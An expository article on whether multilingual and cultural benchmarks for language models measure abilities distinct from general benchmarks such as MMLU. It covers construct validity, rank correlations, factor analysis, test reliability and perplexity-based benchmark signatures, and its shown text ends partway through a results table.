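# Do multilingual and cultural benchmarks measure something different from general benchmarks of language models?

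## What general, multilingual and cultural benchmarks test

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a rule for scoring the replies. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and they can answer written questions. Researchers give many models the same set and compare the percentages they get right. The best-known set is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Various groups have since translated it into dozens of languages, and others have written new tests about the school curricula, celebrities and table manners of particular countries. It is unclear whether all these tests measure anything new. A Swedish test might detect an ability that MMLU misses, or it might rank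 models in much the same order as MMLU does.

AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were an ability, a practice Kearns (2025) criticizes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. For example, they take a model that does well on mathematics problems to reason mathematically. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into three parts: the phenomenon to be measured, a task that represents it, and a metric that turns replies into a score. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a reply as correct only if it agrees with the stored answer. With multiple-choice questions, the stored answer is usually a letter, and blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

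### Four kinds of test

General benchmarks such as MMLU are meant to test broad knowledge or reasoning and are usually written in English. A typical exam question might be "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?", with vitamins A, B12, C and D as the options.

A translated benchmark contains the same questions in another language. In Swedish, the scurvy question becomes *Vilken vitaminbrist orsakar skörbjugg?*, with the same options in the same order and the same correct letter. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to translate 10,363 English medical questions, some of them from MMLU. Translation errors can change a question's content. One draft rendered "non-tender" as *ömmande*, which means "tender" and reverses the clinical finding. Other models then checked the drafts, and the team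 set aside 630 items, nearly all because they had a confirmed error and no accepted correction.

Locally written benchmarks avoid translation by using questions composed in the target language from local sources, often national exams. *SweSAT-1.0* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) takes 867 questions from the Swedish university entrance exam. One of them gives the average of x, y and z as 12 and the sum of y and z as 30, and the candidate must say whether x is greater than 9. The three numbers add up to 36, so x is 6 and the answer is no. Only the wording of this question is Swedish, and a pupil in Seoul could solve it in Korean translation.

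Cultural benchmarks cover facts, customs, norms or values that belong to particular communities, and they can be in any language. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended a collection of questions about everyday life to 33 pairs of language and place. A question in this style for Sweden, one of the places covered, would be "What is the most common snack for school children in Sweden?" in English. In the multiple-choice version, the four options represent different countries, and the correct one is the answer that the most local respondents gave. For each new place, the organisers recruited about five people who had spent at least half their lives there. A correct answer is therefore one that was common among a small panel, which is a weaker standard than for a question about scurvy. The organisers told their annotators that no answer was objectively right or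 wrong.

The four kinds overlap at the edges. Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, presents SwedishFacts, about 1,300 questions on Swedish radio guests and sports events, which is both locally written and cultural. Local authorship alone guarantees little local content. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, labelled test questions as culturally sensitive when they need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and as culturally agnostic otherwise. Only 14.3% of the questions in Skolprov, a set drawn from Swedish entrance and licensing exams, came out as sensitive, against 97.8% in SwedishFacts. (A model, GPT-5.2, did the labelling. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a 500-question sample.)

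General benchmarks also test cultural knowledge. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit of MMLU, which found that 28% of its questions require culturally sensitive knowledge and that 84.9% of the questions that require geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. MMLU is therefore partly a test of North American and European culture, although few people use it as one.

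### What a wrong answer can mean

If a model correctly picks vitamin C when asked a question in English but picks vitamin D when asked the same question in Swedish, the error evidently comes from the language rather than a missing fact. Asking the same questions in both languages isolates this effect fairly well. When Molavi and colleagues had models answer immediately, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, scored 44.9% in English and 32.5% in Swedish, while the much larger Gemma-4-31B scored only 3 points lower in Swedish. When models wrote out their reasoning first, none scored more than 2.7 points lower in Swedish. Five of the six models that could answer with or without written reasoning began their reasoning on a Swedish question by restating it in English, so translation may explain part of the improvement.

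When a model lacks a fact, by contrast, changing the language of the question does not help. One SwedishFacts question is about the sport practised at O-Ringen, a Swedish event. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 correctly answered orienteering, while the 4-billion version invented a competition in martial arts and obstacle running. Across the benchmark, the larger model got 25.0% of the answers right in Swedish and 25.2% on the English translations, so poor Swedish can hardly explain its low score. However, of the questions it answered correctly in one language, it answered only about 68% correctly in the other, which suggests that access to a fact depends partly on the language of the question. Kunz did not test very large commercial systems, which would presumably know more.

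How much a score depends on language skill rather than factual knowledge also varies by place. In the short-answer track run by Ousidhoum and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 61.6% in Swedish and 59.0% in English on questions about Sweden. On questions about Ireland, it scored 41.0% in Irish and 60.0% in English. Since the two English scores are similar, the low Irish-language score probably doesn't mean that the model knew far less about Ireland than about Sweden.

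A model can know the language and the facts and still score poorly because it reasons badly. On the Swedish entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 99.4% of the sentences correctly but got only 45.6% of the quantitative comparisons right, so its Swedish was plainly not the problem. Kurfalı and colleagues had the model reply with a single letter, without writing out any working, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The gap still shows that an average over the whole exam can hide a weakness in one section.

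The remaining source of error is failure to apply a norm. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests this with some 2,600 short English stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he liked the food, and the model must say whether this was acceptable. The rule behind the story is that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food. The model is given either the name of the country, the country with an abstract value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or the rule itself. Even when the rule gave them every fact they needed, the best models of the time stayed below 82%, while people scored 95.6%.

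In norm tests, it can be unclear what counts as an error. *The Culture Within* (2026) builds everyday situations from documented preferences, without naming the country in the situation, and scores whether a model's answers agree with those preferences. According to its instructions for writing questions, the preferences are neither universally correct nor a description of how every individual in a country behaves. Both it and NormAd take their norms from one reference work, the Australian *Cultural Atlas*, so a model may lose marks for disagreeing with that work.

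The scoring itself is sometimes wrong. AI Sweden trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 further on Scandinavian text. This model kept answering SwedishFacts' English questions in Swedish, and the string comparison marked correct answers wrong. The original Llama 3 got full credit for naming Sven-Göran Eriksson's profession, football coach, even though its reply also got parts of his career wrong.

### Construct validity

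Psychologists can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly either, so they faced this problem long before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the field the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In an audit of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence on construct validity.

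*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced two practical checks of what tests measure. Tests of the same thing should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity), and they should agree more than tests of different things that use the same method (discriminant validity). The matrix in the title shows the correlations between all the tests when at least two abilities are each measured by at least two methods.

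To separate the effects of subject and format, one could test medical knowledge and knowledge of Sweden, each with multiple-choice questions and with short written answers. If knowledge of Sweden is a distinct ability, the two Swedish tests should rank models similarly despite their different formats, and each should agree less with the medical test in the same format. If the two multiple-choice tests agree more than the two Swedish tests do, format is affecting the scores more than subject. Existing comparisons seldom include all four tests. Among the native tests that Thellmann and colleagues used, only SwedishFacts had open-ended answers, so they could not tell how much of its weak agreement with translated MMLU came from Swedish content and how much from the format.

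### Rank correlation and overlap

Most of the evidence on agreement between benchmarks consists of rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, not the size of their scores. Here are invented scores for five models on three tests, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | General test | Swedish customs | Korean customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1) | 62 (2) | 66 (1) |
| B | 80 (2) | 70 (1) | 57 (3) |
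| C | 70 (3) | 55 (4) | 61 (2) |
| D | 60 (4) | 58 (3) | 44 (5) |
| E | 50 (5) | 40 (5) | 49 (4) |

Spearman's correlation starts from the difference d between a model's two ranks. For the general and Swedish tests the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. With n models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Kendall's correlation is based on counting pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs. If the tests order eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way (A with B, C with D), Kendall's correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's correlation for the same data is 0.8, so it is a mistake to compare a Spearman figure from one study with a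 Kendall figure from another.

Subtracting 20 points from every Swedish score would leave the rank correlation at 0.8, so a high correlation is compatible with every model doing badly on Sweden. The correlation also depends on which models are included. Agreement looks strong across all five, but the correlation is −1 when only the two best, A and B, are compared. Mixing tiny models with huge ones will produce high correlations between almost any two tests, because the huge models score higher on both.

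Overlap, the degree to which two benchmarks draw on the same capabilities of the models, is a broader notion than rank correlation, which is one of several ways to estimate it. "Cultural benchmarks show low overlap" can mean that cultural tests agree poorly with general tests or that they agree poorly among themselves. In the table, the Swedish and Korean tests each correlate at 0.8 with the general test, but the squared rank differences between the two add up to 14, which gives a correlation of only 0.3. These numbers suggest that MMLU could replace the Swedish test fairly well, but that the Swedish test would be a poor stand-in for cultural competence in general.

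### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that cultural tests measure a separate ability, something like a skill at reading local context that a model could have or lack whatever its general strength. Cultural tests from different countries should then agree with one another more than general strength can explain. There is a rough yardstick for "more". If two cultural tests each correlate at 0.8 with a general test and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, provided the general test measures general ability cleanly. A figure well above 0.64 would favour a separate cultural ability. (The 0.3 in the table lies below it, but with five models that could easily be chance.)

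Another possibility is that benchmarks measure one general ability plus knowledge of local facts. Strong models would then do well everywhere, and the remaining differences would depend on whether a model's training data covered, say, Swedish snacks or Korean ones. This is consistent with studies that find a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind most differences between models. If this explanation is right, cultural tests from different countries should stay near the yardstick or below it, and training on Swedish text should improve results on questions about Sweden but do little for questions about Korea.

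Alternatively, the differences may come mostly from noise and test format. Noise limits how closely two tests can correlate, even if they measure the same thing. If repeated versions of one test correlate at 0.6, and repeated versions of another at 0.9, the highest correlation to expect between the two tests is about √(0.6 × 0.9), or 0.73. Many local tests are short. The smaller of two Swedish-language exam sets that Molavi and colleagues used has 159 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of up to about 8 points either way. On such a test, the 3-point difference between C and D in the table would be too small to distinguish from noise.

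Their own results show how much this can matter. They compared how small models ranked on translated medical questions with how they ranked on two sets of exam questions written in Swedish. For eight models that had learned to reason before answering, the Spearman correlation was 0.98 on both exam sets. For eight configurations that answered without reasoning first, it was 0.79 on the larger set and 0.02 on the smaller. None of those eight scored above 28.9% on either set, where guessing earns 20%, so there was hardly any real difference between them to detect. A reader who saw only the 0.02 might have concluded that translated and Swedish-written exams measure unrelated abilities.

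## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Ten benchmarks give 45 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Psychologists had the same problem with batteries of mental tests, and since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 they have used factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions that could produce all the correlations. Much of the evidence that language models have a general ability comes from this method.

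### How factor analysis works

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1. A benchmark marked out of 10 then counts as much as one marked out of 100. The analyst then calculates a correlation for every pair of columns, usually Pearson's, which depends on how far apart the models score as well as their order. Here is an invented result for four benchmarks.

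| | Mathematics | Science | Swedish customs | Korean customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.72 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Swedish customs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Korean customs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

Suppose that a single general strength, g, lies behind all four tests. A model's score on test i is then

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

The loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and e is everything else that affects the score. If the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for science and 0.6 for each customs test reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between mathematics and science is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the correlation between two customs tests is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Real correlations never fit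 exactly, so software searches for the loadings that reproduce them most closely.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for mathematics and 36% for Swedish customs. Statisticians call the remainder the test's uniqueness. The factor explains an average of 54% of the variance in the four tests.

If the Swedish and Korean tests correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.36, one factor would no longer explain the correlations. The extra 0.24 would have to come from something that the two customs tests share and the other tests lack, so the analyst would add a second factor. A separate cultural ability should produce this pattern, but the analyst can detect it only if the table includes several cultural tests. With the Swedish test alone, the analysis would count any cultural ability as part of that test's uniqueness, along with noise and knowledge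 of Swedish facts.

How many factors to keep depends partly on convention. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random tables of the same size. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test contributes.

### Evidence for a general factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The factor therefore explains 59% of the variance in scores even on Humanity's Last Exam.

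*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found much the same in a July 2026 snapshot of the company's leaderboard. The paper used complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single factor was again enough.

Earlier studies agreed less with one another. Kearns summarises the first two. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to group the tests according to a theory of human abilities, but the scores of their 591 models did not fit that grouping. The scores did fit a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

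Kearns's own data covered 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of English puzzles on subjects such as sarcasm, dates and formal logic. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared (not of all variance, so the figure is not comparable with the 75% above). The factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which is the usual measure of its size. Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size, but his other results suggest that the shape of the percentage scale, more than size, merged several factors into one. When he transformed the scores to stretch out differences near the bottom and top of the scale, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed those shares. Since his method lets factors correlate, a general strength could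 still lie behind all three.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many more dimensions. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, they tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension and specialist question answering. They used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general strength across several of them. These methods can't fully explain the higher count, because Kaiser's rule gave Zhu only one factor. The tasks were also more varied, ranging from film reviews to legal contracts. The eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random, so they are probably not just an accident of the sample.

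Scores on benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, are less strongly correlated. *Messier* (2026) uses principal component analysis, which is simpler than factor analysis and doesn't separate shared variance from the rest. The first component explains 54.8% of the variance across five broad groups of agent benchmarks but only 25.0–33.5% across individual benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks had scores for as few as five models, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlations.

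A second dimension may reflect how a developer trains its models rather than a human-like ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, cites an analysis by Burnham (2025) whose second dimension was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Similarly, if Chinese tests load together on one factor, that factor could reflect how Chinese developers train their models.

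A test can also add information without forming a factor of its own. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and they did not form a separate factor. Yet when he hid one of them and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors predicted better than one. The improvement was modest, a reduction of 0.037 in squared error on a scale where each test's variance is 1, and three factors did worse than one when he used prediction methods based on decision trees. The same could be true of cultural tests, so the lack of a cultural factor would not show that they are redundant.

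### Analyses that include multilingual tests

The general factor has hardly been tested on languages other than English. None of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues used is multilingual or cultural. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover professional work, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The tasks that Maimon and colleagues list for their factors are in English, and Ilić and Gignac relied mostly on MMLU. Kearns had to drop a BIG-Bench Hard task about translation errors because the leaderboard did not report it for every model. Burnell and colleagues came closest to regional variety, with a task based on the International Corpus of English, which collects English from different countries.

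A factor found in such tests may not extend to the missing ones. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that an unusual test can reveal a difference between models that standard benchmarks miss.

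*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) included multilingual tests but used a different method. It scored seven models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages and divided the variance in scores among models, benchmarks, languages and combinations of these. On nine tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. Two of the nine, INCLUDE and the Indian benchmark MILU, have regional content, so the result suggests that a general strength carries over to multilingual tests. But five of the nine were versions of MMLU, and the models ranged from 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, so broad agreement among the tests was likely in any case.

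On the six reasoning tests, the combination of model and benchmark had the largest share, 46.3%. Compared with other models, a model could do well on one test and badly on another. Some of the tests required written answers to mathematics problems and others were multiple choice, so question format may account for some of these differences.

### Translation quality as a predictor

Tests in many languages are expensive to write, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 14 models translate English sentences into other languages, rated the translations with seven automatic measures, and compared the ratings with the models' scores on nine multilingual benchmarks. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that they treat as representative, the best measure had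 a median correlation of 0.91 with benchmark scores. *BenchMAX* (2025) makes a similar comparison and finds that skill at translating text from a test's subject area generally predicts scores on that test better than skill at translating general text.

Issaka and colleagues calculated each of these correlations across languages within one model. The value of 0.91 for Phi-4 means that it answers questions well in the languages it translates into well. The correlations don't measure whether the best translators among the 14 models are also the best at answering questions. Training on more text in a language probably improves both skills in that language, so the scores could correlate even if the skills had little else in common.

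Agreement varied considerably between benchmarks. The correlation between Belebele, a reading test, and one measure reached 0.94 across 115 languages. This may be partly because Belebele takes its passages from the same collection of sentences that Issaka and colleagues used for one of their translation tests. INCLUDE agreed least, with a median correlation of 0.62. One possible reason is that it tests local knowledge, and a model can write fluent Greek without knowing Greek law. Another is that it asks different questions in different languages, so a low score may only mean that one country's questions are harder.

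A few of the other correlations are too fragile to interpret because they cover only three languages. Even if translation quality and test scores were unrelated, three languages would produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

### Why a high correlation does not prove a shared ability

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because larger models do better on both, whether or not the tests have anything specific in common. In the same way, among schoolchildren of all ages, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similar question formats can also make scores correlate.

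The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on the range of model sizes in the sample. Suppose that each test's score reflects general strength plus a component specific to that test, and that this component has a standard deviation of 5 points across models. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, general strength might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the tests would correlate at 15²/(15² + 5²) = 0.9. Among models of similar size, general strength might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and the same two tests would correlate at 5²/(5² + 5²) = 0.5.

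Real data show similar drops. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After he removed the effect of date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

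*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is one of the few papers to compare scores on a translated benchmark with a measure of cultural sensitivity. Across 100 combinations of ten leading models and ten languages, accuracy on 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, correlated with cultural sensitivity at 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.23 after subtracting each model's average and each language's average. Most of the original correlation therefore came from some models being better overall and some languages being easier overall. If a model scores higher on Global-MMLU in German than its average and the German average would predict, that reveals little about its cultural sensitivity in German.

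Adjusting for model size and release date can remove too much, because both may well be causes of ability, as age is for vocabulary. Zhu points out that the part of the scores that release date predicts includes real progress. If a correlation shrinks after such an adjustment, the tests share less beyond what size or date predicts, but they may still measure a general ability.

### Why a low correlation does not prove separate abilities

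The correlation between repeated versions of a test, known as its reliability, equals the share of the variance in its scores that is not chance error. Chance errors on two tests are unrelated, so they add to the variance of each test without adding anything to what the tests share. The correlation shrinks as a result, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

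Suppose the true correlation between a general test and a cultural test is 0.9, so they measure almost the same thing, but their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.49, low enough to suggest two separate abilities. Dividing the observed correlation by √(0.5 × 0.6) recovers the true one only if the reliability estimates are accurate, and benchmark studies seldom report reliabilities. If the estimates are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

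Shorter tests are less reliable. A model that gets 70% right on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the true scores of the models being compared have a standard deviation of 5 points, the test's reliability is 5²/(5² + 4.6²), or about 0.54. With 1,000 questions, it would be 0.92. Federiakin (2025) argues in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that reliability is generally not a concern for benchmarks because they contain so many questions. That is reasonable for MMLU, which has 15,908 questions, but not for many local tests, such as the Swedish medical exam, which has 159.

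Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If their true scores varied by 15 points instead of 5, the same 100 questions would have a reliability of about 0.91. Comparing only the leading models, whose scores are closer together, may help remove the effect of size, but it makes noise a bigger problem. Noise may partly explain the 0.23 in *XL-SafetyBench*, since the differences that remain after subtracting the averages are presumably small.

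Having few models makes correlations erratic rather than systematically lower. An observed correlation of 0.6 across ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89, whereas with 100 models the range would be 0.46 to 0.71. Adding more questions to each test would not help much. Large samples may also contain fewer independent models than they seem to, because several entries may be versions of one model. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. Smaller factors are especially sensitive to which models are sampled. *BenchScope* (2026) identifies a dimension in the coding test BigCodeBench that neatly separates web-scraping tasks from data analysis, but only the first two dimensions reappeared in different halves of the sample of models.

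Scores near the ceiling weaken correlations much as a short test does. On 200 questions, a model with 97% accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the order of several models between 96% and 98% is mostly due to chance. Zhu cites an audit by Akhtar and colleagues (2026) in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models. If a general test is saturated and a cultural test isn't, the two will correlate weakly, and the cultural test will look distinctive because of a problem with the general test.

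We can also use a test's reliability to split its uniqueness into noise and stable differences between models. In the invented table, general strength left 64% of the variance in the Swedish customs test unexplained. If the test's reliability were 0.7, noise would account for 30 of those 64 percentage points. The other 34 would be stable differences, which could come from knowledge of Sweden or from the way the test's questions are posed. If the reliability were 0.36, all 64 points would be noise, and the test would measure nothing beyond general strength.

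## Overlap measured from the text models find predictable

A correlation between scores on two tests partly reflects the models' general strength and the format of the questions. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing benchmarks through ordinary text. For each benchmark, they searched web pages, books and code for a "benchmark signature", a set of words whose predictability to a model forecasts its score. Two benchmarks overlap if the models that predict one signature relatively well also predict the other relatively well. The study covers 32 models and 89 tests (88 in an earlier version), and Wu, Bao and colleagues report in the abstract that cultural benchmarks overlap unusually little.

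### Perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm". A model that gave "Stockholm" a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that word, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. For a passage of N tokens, perplexity is the geometric mean of these values:

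$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Low perplexity suggests that a model saw similar text in training. Perplexity can therefore hint at what a model knows without asking it questions, so question format can't directly affect the measurement. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on single words. Averaging it over 30-word windows or whole documents mostly blurred the differences between words whose perplexity predicts scores well and words whose perplexity doesn't.

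Perplexities of different models are not fully comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy compared 19 models on the same text and found that these differences can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. The effect may be larger for single words than for long passages. Wu and colleagues recorded only the last token of each word, so a model that splits "antagonists" into "antagon" and "ists" only has to predict the easy ending, while another model may have to predict the whole word.

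### How to build a signature

The text came from RedPajama, a public collection of training data. Wu and colleagues took a sample of about a billion tokens, split it at the spaces, and gave each model up to 30 preceding words as context for the next one. After random thinning, they had perplexities for 16.9 million words in context. (The paper gives a starting pool of 8.45 billion, but keeping one in fifty of those would leave 169 million. A pool of 845 million would fit both the final figure and the size of the sample, so the exponent is probably a slip.)

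They then screened the words separately for each benchmark. Let $y_k$ be model k's score on the benchmark and $p_{k,j}$ its perplexity on word j. The screening statistic adds up a term for every pair of models:

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k<l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\bigl(\operatorname{rank}(p_{k,j}) - \operatorname{rank}(p_{l,j})\bigr)$$

Suppose three models score 90, 70 and 50, and their perplexities on a word are 4, 6 and 20 (ranks 1, 2 and 3). The three pairs of models contribute −1, −2 and −1, so γ is −4, the lowest value for three models. If the best model had the highest perplexity and the worst had the lowest, γ would be +4. An irrelevant word usually has a γ near 0. Wu and colleagues kept the 1% of words with the highest values and the 1% with the lowest, about 338,000 in all, so the candidates include words that stronger models find harder to predict.

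When no models tie, this statistic equals Spearman's correlation multiplied by n(n² − 1)/6, where n is the number of models, although the paper calls it a variant of Kendall's correlation. This explains why the team got 99.5% of the same words when it tried Spearman's correlation instead.

Many candidates carry the same information, so a second stage, forward selection, picks a small set that works well together. It starts with no words and adds the one that most improves a linear prediction of the benchmark scores. It then adds the next most useful word, and so on. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) decides when to stop. Apart from a constant, it is

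$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k$$

where RSS is the sum of squared prediction errors and k is the number of fitted coefficients. Lower is better. Each new word adds 2, so with 32 models it has to reduce the squared error by at least 6% to be worth including. The typical signature ended up with about 30 words.

Some of the words make sense, such as "unexplained" in the medicine signature, which comes from a passage on heart monitoring for patients who take methadone. Others seem arbitrary. The coding signature includes "evil", from notes on the raven in Poe's poem, and the instruction-following signature includes "Malaysia", from a description of a printing company near the capital. In its ICLR 2026 abstract, *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* reports that only the knowledge signature matches its subject, and suggests that language models may organise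 meaning differently from people. A simpler explanation is that a search through 338,000 candidates will find some that fit 32 scores by chance.

### How to compare two signatures

To measure the overlap between two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues first rescale each model's perplexities by subtracting that model's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then average each model's rescaled values over the words in each benchmark's signature. The signature overlap is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of 32 averages, with one average per model in each set.

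The rescaling can remove differences in general strength between models, leaving only each model's relative strengths. If a strong model has perplexities of 2, 4 and 6 on three words and a weak one has 20, 40 and 60, both end up with −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Real models don't differ this neatly, but the step resembles the subtraction of averages in *XL-SafetyBench*. Low signature overlap is therefore compatible with a strong general factor. It means only that a model unusually familiar with one signature for its overall level need not be unusually familiar with the other.

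Averaging may also understate overlap. A signature can include both words that strong models find easier and words they find harder, and the average gives both the same sign, so they partly cancel out.

### Question similarity, scores and signatures

Wu and colleagues compared signature overlap with two simpler measures. The simplest is how similar the questions' text is. They drew equal numbers of questions from two benchmarks, joined each set into one text, and compared the two texts using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Similarity mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the benchmarks belonged to the same category. The method cuts off each text at the embedding model's maximum length, so in large samples only the first questions count. Even a perfect measure of text similarity would miss much of the overlap in the abilities tested, because differently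 worded questions can require the same ability.

Correlations between scores were high almost everywhere, which is unsurprising for models ranging from GPT-2 medium, with a few hundred million parameters, to Gemma 3, with 27 billion. They were significantly higher, around 0.8, when two tests came from the same family, such as MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, or had the same question format. Wu and colleagues had expected family to make little difference, because each family covers very different subjects. They write that MMLU history aligns more closely with MMLU chemistry than with another history benchmark, but this must be an illustration rather than a result, because their list has no history test outside MMLU.

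The study can't separate the effect of format from the effect of family, because all the multiple-choice tests in the format comparison come from MMLU and all six true-or-false tests come from BIG-Bench Hard. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible causes: developers may train models on particular answer formats, questions from several parts of a family may have leaked into the training data together, and all tests require some reading and instruction following. Whatever the cause, it could also raise the correlation between MMLU and a multiple-choice quiz about Sweden.

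Signature overlap was much lower and varied more by subject. It averaged 0.285 between tests with the same function, such as two mathematics tests, and about 0.1 between tests with different functions. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, as one would expect since both require careful deduction. Sharing a family or format made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that signatures measure abilities more cleanly than scores do, but a very noisy measure would also show no effect of format.

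Some of the functions contain very few tests. Mathematics consists of five MMLU subjects and logic of two, while coding and instruction following have one benchmark each. The finding that coding overlaps least with everything else therefore rests on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Instruction following overlapped with logic more than the logic tests overlapped with each other, but there is only one pair of logic tests. Wu and colleagues say such results could mean that the abilities depend on one another or that a benchmark tests skills it was not meant to test, and signature overlap alone can't show which.

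### The finding about cultural tests

For each category of tests, Wu and colleagues compared the average overlap between tests within the category with the average overlap between tests from different categories. They used 10,000 random resamples to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

| Category | Overlap inside the category, relative to overlap between categories | p-value |
|---|---|---|
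| Science and engineering | +42% | 0.00 |
| Social science | +41% | 0.00 |
| Reasoning | +21% | 0.00 |
| Medicine | +6% | 0.54 |
| Business | +2% | 0.70 |
| Language | −10% | 0.15 |
| World knowledge | −17% | 0.01 |
| Humanities | −46% | 0.00 |

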